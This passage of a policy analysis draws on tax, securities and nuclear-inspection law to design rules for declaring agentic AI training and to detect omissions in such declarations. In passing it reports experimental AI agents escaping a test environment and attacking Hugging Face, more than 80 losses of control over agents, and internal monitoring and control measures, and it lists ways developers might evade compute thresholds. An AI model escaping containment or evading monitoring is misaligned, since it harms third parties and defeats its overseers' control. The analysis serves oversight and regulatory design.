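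Even a very broad general rule can fail if courts narrow it, as they did with section 260 of Australia's 1936 income tax act. In *Mullens* (1976), the High Court let a firm of stockbrokers keep deductions for money put into oil exploration, even though the firm was seeking a tax benefit, because the act expressly offered those deductions. The section stopped applying to new arrangements in May 1981. If a declaration rule expressly exempts runs below 10²³ FLOP, a court could similarly conclude that developers may choose runs small enough to qualify. Each exemption should therefore state that it is subject to the general rule.

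### The ban on structuring

A 1970 law requires American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums into smaller deposits, and in 1986 Congress made this a crime in itself (31 U.S.C. § 5324). A person who structures transactions to evade the reports can go to prison for up to five years, even if the money comes from a lawful source.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 had bought cashier's checks from several banks, each for less than $10,000. He knew the banks had to report larger cash transactions, and he meant to avoid the reports. The statute punished only "willful" violations, and the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting transactions this way, called structuring, was illegal. Congress removed that requirement for structuring the same year, but prosecutors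 must still prove that the defendant meant to evade a report.

A similar ban for training would apply to the developer that sized its four runs to stay below the threshold, but not to the one that paused to replace faulty chips. It would be a poor substitute for counting the runs together, because someone would have to prove the developer's purpose every time. Canada's rule for cash automatically adds up a customer's transactions over 24 hours. A regulator could use a similar count to decide what developers must declare, and keep the ban for deliberate splitting.

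American enforcement also shows the danger of inferring purpose from a pattern. Officials could seize a bank account on suspicion if its owner made repeated deposits below $10,000, and an innocent owner might spend $20,000 or more to recover the money. After press reports in 2014, the IRS narrowed its use of these seizures. Small runs are even more ordinary in AI development than small deposits are in banking, so a pattern of them should be enough for regulators to ask questions but not to impose sanctions.

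### Reporting arrangements in advance

Tax authorities want to learn of schemes before they spread. Since 2004, the UK's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime has required promoters to report schemes with certain features, called hallmarks. It gives each scheme a reference number that users enter on their tax returns. DAC6, an EU directive adopted in 2018, requires advisers to report cross-border arrangements with listed hallmarks, generally within 30 days. One hallmark is a fee that depends on the tax saved. If there is no outside adviser, the taxpayer must report the arrangement. A reported arrangement is not necessarily unlawful.

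Equivalent hallmarks for training could be:

| Feature | Gap that it might indicate |
|---|---|
| A run ends at 80–100% of the threshold, and another starts from its weights within 90 days | Division into runs |
| A company sends out weights under an agreement to license back the trained result | Training by an independent company |
| A contract forbids a supplier to describe how it trained a model or produced agent sessions | Undeclared agent data |
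| A developer moves only the agentic stage to a country without a declaration rule | Training abroad |
| An adviser's fee depends on the developer not having to declare | Any of them |

Lawyers, training contractors and brokers who arrange computing would be among those required to report. A large laboratory may need none of them, so most reports would have to come from the laboratory itself. These reports would still be useful, because the regulator could see a new arrangement early and amend the rule before others copied it. The list of hallmarks would have to stay short, since one such as "trains in several stages" would apply to almost every model.

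### Attributing an affiliate's training to its parent

A company can leave profits in a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Under controlled foreign company rules, many countries tax the parent on some of those profits, whether or not the subsidiary pays them out. US law, for instance, generally treats a foreign company as controlled if more than half of it belongs to American shareholders who each own at least 10%.

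In the running example, such a rule would attribute a controlled foreign affiliate's 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP of agentic training to the parent, even if the affiliate sent back only recordings of its agent, or nothing. Because this covers more training than a rule that attributes training to the model that received it, the parent should have to report the affiliate's training as a separate entry and add it to a model's total only if it contributed to that model.

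European law limits these tax rules. In *Cadbury Schweppes* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that Britain could apply its version to subsidiaries elsewhere in the EU only if they were wholly artificial. A declaration rule should not copy that limit, because an affiliate with real staff and a real data center may have trained a very capable agent. The parent would also only have to provide information rather than pay a second tax.

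### Evidence on whether the rules work

It is hard to measure whether anti-avoidance rules reduce avoidance, because successful avoidance leaves little trace. *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (2022) notes that economists cannot observe profit shifting directly and do not agree on how to estimate it. They infer it from where companies report profits and what tax rates they pay there.

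Thresholds allow a more direct test, because people who avoid one tend to cluster just below it. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, sort a bank's transactions by size and fit a smooth curve to those far from the threshold. The curve estimates how many transactions of each size there would be if nobody were splitting them. Their measure of manipulation is:

ζ = Σ(below) (n − n̂) + Σ(above) (n̂ − n)

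Here n is the share of transactions observed in a size band and n̂ is the share the curve predicts. The sums cover the bands just below and just above the threshold. If the curve predicts 3% on each side and the bank observes 5% below and 1% above, ζ is 4%. In simulations, the method could detect splitting that affected as few as 0.1% to 0.5% of transactions. It found no sign of splitting in real data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank.

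That result does not show that a ban works, because it came from a test of whether criminals had learned Spar Nord's confidential thresholds. But it does suggest that a regulator could usefully keep a public threshold for declarations and a lower, secret one for selecting runs to inspect, much as American banks commonly set confidential alert levels below the public $10,000 limit. The statistical test itself would work badly for training declarations, because the simulations used 50,000 and 250,000 transactions and a regulator would probably receive far fewer reports of large training runs.

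Drafters can also search for gaps before a rule takes effect. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 on past tax schemes. The models had to judge whether a scheme worked, fill in a missing step, and devise whole schemes from the background, goals and legal authorities. None consistently devised workable schemes, but one invented a new strategy. Today's models are much stronger, so a regulator could reasonably have several of them look for gaps in a draft declaration rule, with lawyers and engineers checking the results, though developers could run the same search.

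### Objections and replies

The main objection to general rules is that they create uncertainty. A developer can compare a run's computation with 10²³ FLOP but cannot be sure how an official will judge the "substance" of a new training method. Yew and colleagues recommend clarifying the AI Act's definitions and adding technical standards, including one for counting computation when training is spread over many devices. They also acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to socially beneficial innovation. Under a vague rule, a cautious developer might give up a cheaper or safer method because it resembled avoidance.

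Tax authorities reduce this uncertainty with advance rulings, in which a taxpayer describes a plan and receives an official answer before acting. For training, the regulator would have to answer within days, and it could publish the answer without the developer's name so that others could rely on it. A safe harbor, a set of conditions under which the general rule cannot apply, would make many of these rulings unnecessary. It could cover any developer whose agentic training totals less than 10²² FLOP across all its models and affiliates.

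Critics also fear that officials will use a broad rule selectively, for instance against a company that has displeased the government. An independent panel and published reasons make that harder. So does the double reasonableness test, though it would let some clever arrangements through.

The fairness objection is strongest when a penalty applies retroactively. In 2008 the British government changed the law on certain offshore trust schemes, effective from the day people first used them. India introduced a general rule in 2012 that could have applied to past deals, and after much controversy announced in 2015 that it would delay the rule by two years. A declaration rule can treat filing and penalties separately. A developer whose arrangement turns out to be covered should have to file the missing declaration, but should pay a penalty only if it had fair warning.

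### Where the comparison breaks

Tax is an amount of money, so when a court disregards a scheme, it can recalculate the tax as though the scheme had never existed, as the American authorities did with the $78.5 million loss. Agentic training has no comparable unit. A court can add up FLOP, but the total does not show how much more capable the training made the model, and experts still disagree about whether DPO is reinforcement learning. The judges in *Gregory* could also rely on a settled idea of what a business reorganization was for. A court ruling on a training declaration would have no earlier cases on such declarations to follow, while tax courts have generations of cases like *Gregory*.

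The slowness of courts matters even more. The Blums' loss dated from 1999, and the Tenth Circuit decided their appeal, which concerned deadlines, in November 2026. A government can collect a tax late, with interest, but by the time a court ruled on a training arrangement, the model would be obsolete or its weights would be on thousands of computers. The doctrines are therefore better suited to deciding what a developer must disclose before certification or release than to litigation afterward.

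### A model clause

Drafters could place a general clause behind the specific counting rules:

1. A developer must declare a model if the steps that produced it, taken together, include more than 10²³ FLOP of agentic training.
2. A step counts whatever its name, timing or location, if the developer carried it out, ordered it, or agreed before it began to use the result.
3. A developer must pay a penalty for failing to declare only if avoiding a declaration was one of its main purposes and it had not disclosed the arrangement to the regulator in advance.

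The duty in the first two parts depends on substance, so obtaining the information doesn't require proof of motive, which matters only for the penalty.

**Four planned runs.** The steps include 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP of agentic training, so the developer must declare the model, whatever its reason for dividing the work. It pays no penalty if it had good engineering reasons, but it does if internal messages show that it chose the size of the runs to avoid declaring the model.

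**An agent licensed back.** An independent company runs the agentic stage at its own risk and licenses the resulting agent to the developer. If the two agreed on the license before training began, the stage counts as the developer's. If the company trained the agent first and offered it afterward, the clause does not apply, and the regulator would have to rely on the supplier's statement.

**Ability added while the model runs.** Suppose the developer does little agentic training and gets much of the same performance by letting the model make many attempts at each task and using software to keep the best one. The clause doesn't cover this, because running a model is not a step that produced it. Ansari found the same gap in existing compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* estimates that a developer can usually replace about 99% of training compute by using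 100 to 1,000 times more computation than is optimal for each answer. If that held for agentic training, the developer could cut its agentic training from 2.4 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fortieth of the threshold, and truthfully declare nothing. A court could not interpret "training" broadly enough to cover this, so the regulator would need to test the model together with the software that runs it.

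## Is a true but incomplete declaration a breach, and how would the omission come to light?

The model clause in the previous section makes an omission a breach by spelling out what a developer has to declare. Many rules are less explicit, so if the developer in the running example describes only its first three stages, an official may have to argue that true statements broke the law. American securities law has a well-developed answer to this problem, because companies sometimes describe their business to investors accurately but leave out the bad news.

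### Silence and half-truths

Rule 10b-5(b) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits leaving out a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether the second prohibition covers complete silence. Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor,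 sued, arguing that another SEC rule, Item 303, had required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its revenue.

The Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the company to speak. A half-truth does, because the missing fact makes something the company said misleading. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them only that he had dessert.

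The Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, under which a company can be liable simply for leaving out a fact that the law requires in a registration statement, the document it files before offering securities to the public. The SEC can also still act against violations of Item 303. Macquarie's silence could therefore still have been a breach of a disclosure duty, but Moab could not sue over it under Rule 10b-5(b) unless the omission made a particular statement misleading.

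### What the form asks

Training declarations are not securities filings, but the same distinction helps in designing a form. The table applies it to the running example.

| The form asks | The developer writes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about training | Nothing | Pure omission |
| "Describe how you trained the model" | "We trained the model in three stages" | Half-truth, since readers will assume there were only three |
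| "Describe how you trained the model" | "Training included pre-training and reasoning training" | Open to dispute, since "included" suggests there may be more |
| "State the computation used for all agentic training" | "0 FLOP" | False |
| "State the computation used for all agentic training" | Nothing | Missing answer, which an inspector can see |

A developer asked specifically about all its agentic training can omit some of it only by answering falsely or leaving a visible blank. If the developer is asked only to describe its training, it can choose what to mention, and an official then has to argue about what a reader would have inferred.

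However, specific questions cover only what their drafters thought of. A developer that used Chen and Yuille's method, in which the model proposes single actions that nobody carries out, could truthfully enter zero for agentic reinforcement learning. The form could therefore end with a request to list any training the developer left out because it believed the definitions did not cover it. An honest developer that read the rule narrowly would have to reveal its interpretation, and the regulator could disagree before certifying the model. A dishonest developer would have to give a second false answer, which would make it harder to blame the first on a misunderstanding.

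### What current AI law punishes

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. This power took effect in August 2026.

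A formal request must specify the information the Commission wants, so whether a reply is incomplete depends largely on the question. If the Commission asked for every reinforcement learning run in which the model used tools, a reply without the agentic stage would clearly be incomplete. If it asked only for total computation, a total that included the agentic stage would be a complete answer, although it would not reveal what the model was trained to do.

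A provider can also be in breach before anyone asks it for information. The Act requires the provider's technical documentation to cover the design of the training process, and leaving out an entire stage would be hard to defend. But the Commission might not discover the omission until it requested the documentation.

California's SB 53 has a narrower ban. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A true but partial account of training would violate the ban only if it misled readers about one of these subjects. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which would help a developer that relied on a respectable but narrow definition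 of "agentic".

Several of these limits came late in the legislative process. A California Legislature committee's analysis from September 2025 lists the good-faith exemption among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. For a company just above the law's $500 million revenue cutoff, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty applies to each violation, so several omissions could cost more.

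### Complaints against OpenAI

The first public allegation under SB 53 concerned a safety framework rather than a training declaration. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden capabilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

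OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. But it admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

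OpenAI had published its interpretation in the model's safety report, so this was an open dispute about wording rather than concealment. A training declaration would have given both sides better evidence because it could have shown how much the model had practiced long tasks, which bears directly on whether it was likely to have long-range autonomy.

In a different matter, California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring, and brings the case under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity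 failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged violations.

Part of the case concerns incomplete disclosure. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI's defense would be stronger if it presented the 27 as examples than if it presented them as a full list, which would be a half-truth. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI acknowledged the July attack in an August report and said it was isolating its tests better and adding monitoring.

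The larger figure apparently emerged because the state had the power to demand information. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that the law relies on companies to design and disclose their safety practices but gives public bodies ways to check their claims. They argue that California must strengthen its ability to make these checks and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

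### Correctness and completeness in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors learned that checking what a state has declared is different from checking that it has declared everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Until 1991 it concentrated on whether states' declarations were correct. Its inspectors measured the declared material at the declared sites and compared the results with the state's accounts.

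Iraq passed these inspections. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret program to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA had been inspecting declared material for years.

In North Korea, the evidence of an omission came from a plant the country had declared. North Korea reported in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA analyzed samples from the plant and concluded that North Korea had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites that it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

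In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a stronger agreement. Joining is voluntary, but states that join must also declare activities that support a nuclear program but may involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also take environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work.

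An inspector who compares three declared training stages with the logs for those stages checks only correctness, as the IAEA did in Iraq. The closest equivalent to a centrifuge part would be something a developer needs for agentic training, such as a training environment, a grader or a store of recorded sessions. A rule could require developers to declare these even if they had not used them on the model in question. That would create some false alarms, because developers also use environments to test finished models.

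The comparison is weaker for physical evidence. Plutonium processing leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a data center looks much the same after agentic training as it did before. Inspectors of AI developers would have to rely more on people and records.

### Whistleblowers and other sources

In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues assess several ways to verify how much computation a developer used. They do not discuss supplier contracts, and their methods mostly concern amounts of computation rather than kinds of training. The table applies their findings to an agentic training stage omitted from a declaration.

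| Source | What it could show | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | That the stage took place, and what the model practiced | Protection from retaliation and a confidential channel |
| Cloud providers | Who rented chips, and an upper limit on computation | A duty on cloud providers, often in other countries |
| Supplier contracts | That the developer bought tasks, sessions or training | Power to demand documents from suppliers |
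| The model's performance | That its abilities do not fit its declared training | None for a public model, access for a private one |

Employees are the best source for finding an omission, because the engineers who ran the agentic stage know what it was. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, which matters when another company did the training.

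SB 53's special protections cover a smaller group, the employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only runs training might not qualify, and lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Legislature committee's analysis. California's general labor law protects other employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. But that protection is least certain for an incomplete declaration, because it may depend on whether an employee could reasonably think the omission was illegal. A declaration rule should protect anyone who reports undeclared training, even if a lawyer later concludes that the rule did not cover that training.

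The engineers also need to know what the developer declared. If the declaration is confidential, the person who ran a training stage may never learn that the stage was left out of it. A rule could require the developer to show each training team the part of the declaration that covers its work, and to have the team's leader sign that part.

Cloud records can reveal a stage that no employee reports. Erben and colleagues explain that prolonged access to tens of thousands of linked chips suggests a large training run. The agentic stage in the example is too small to stand out, since fewer than a thousand chips could finish it within days. Cloud providers could also be required to identify large customers, their owners and their stated purposes, as banks do to prevent money laundering. But about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to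 enforce this requirement.

As an alternative, the study suggests encouraging developers to ask their cloud providers for records and submit them voluntarily. These records could help confirm a declared run, but they would be poor evidence that the declaration is complete, because a developer could choose not to ask the provider that hosted an undeclared run.

Contracts can help expose some omissions, since a purchase of agent tasks or outside training gives an inspector a reason to ask what the developer did with it. The AI Act's formal requests for information go to the model's provider, so the Commission cannot use them to demand a vendor's invoices. A declaration rule would need to give the regulator that power separately.

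### Models that perform too well

Testing the finished model can also reveal an omission. Test scores tend to improve predictably with the computation used in pre-training, so Erben and colleagues suggest working backward from a model's scores to estimate that computation. A regulator could use the estimate for spot checks without seeing any trade secrets.

The method needs some adjustment to find agentic training. An inspector could estimate the amount of training once from tests of general knowledge and again from long tasks with tools. If the second estimate were far higher, the developer would have to explain the difference. For example, Golubev and colleagues more than tripled a model's score on a software-repair benchmark through agentic training and some initial fine-tuning. A jump that large would be conspicuous if a developer had declared only single-response training.

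A high score cannot prove what kind of training produced it. In *daVinci-Dev*, a base model did even better on the same benchmark after only imitating recorded sessions. The pattern of errors may reveal more. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that multi-turn training helped a small model most just after it had made a mistake, so an inspector could place a model in the middle of a failing task and measure how often it recovers. Imitating an agent might also teach a model to recover, but the developer would have to declare that training too, under the wider duty to report agent data.

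This evidence is most useful for deciding whom to question. Forensic analysis of the weights, training logs and compute budgets could then help confirm or dispel the suspicion.

### The White House Accord's auditors

Outside auditors may soon have access to some of these records. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to an end-of-month deadline for hiring the auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*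 (2026).

The White House says the auditors will "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That phrase could cover a model's training history, but an auditor could also satisfy it by testing only the finished model. Stan also reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The control standards may settle whether auditors have to examine training history.

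If the auditors do examine training, they should look for omissions by starting with records that the developer did not prepare for the declaration, such as chip schedules and payments to suppliers, and tracing them to declared stages. Financial auditors test whether accounts are complete in the same way, by starting with invoices or delivery records and looking for each one in the accounts. When they start with the accounts and look for the invoices, they are testing whether recorded sales are real. An auditor who receives only a list of declared runs cannot check for omissions this way.

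The Accord is nonbinding, so an auditor's discovery of an undeclared run would not by itself make the omission illegal, but it would put the company on notice. If the company then repeated statements about its safety practices that the discovery had shown to be misleading, it would have trouble claiming good faith under SB 53.
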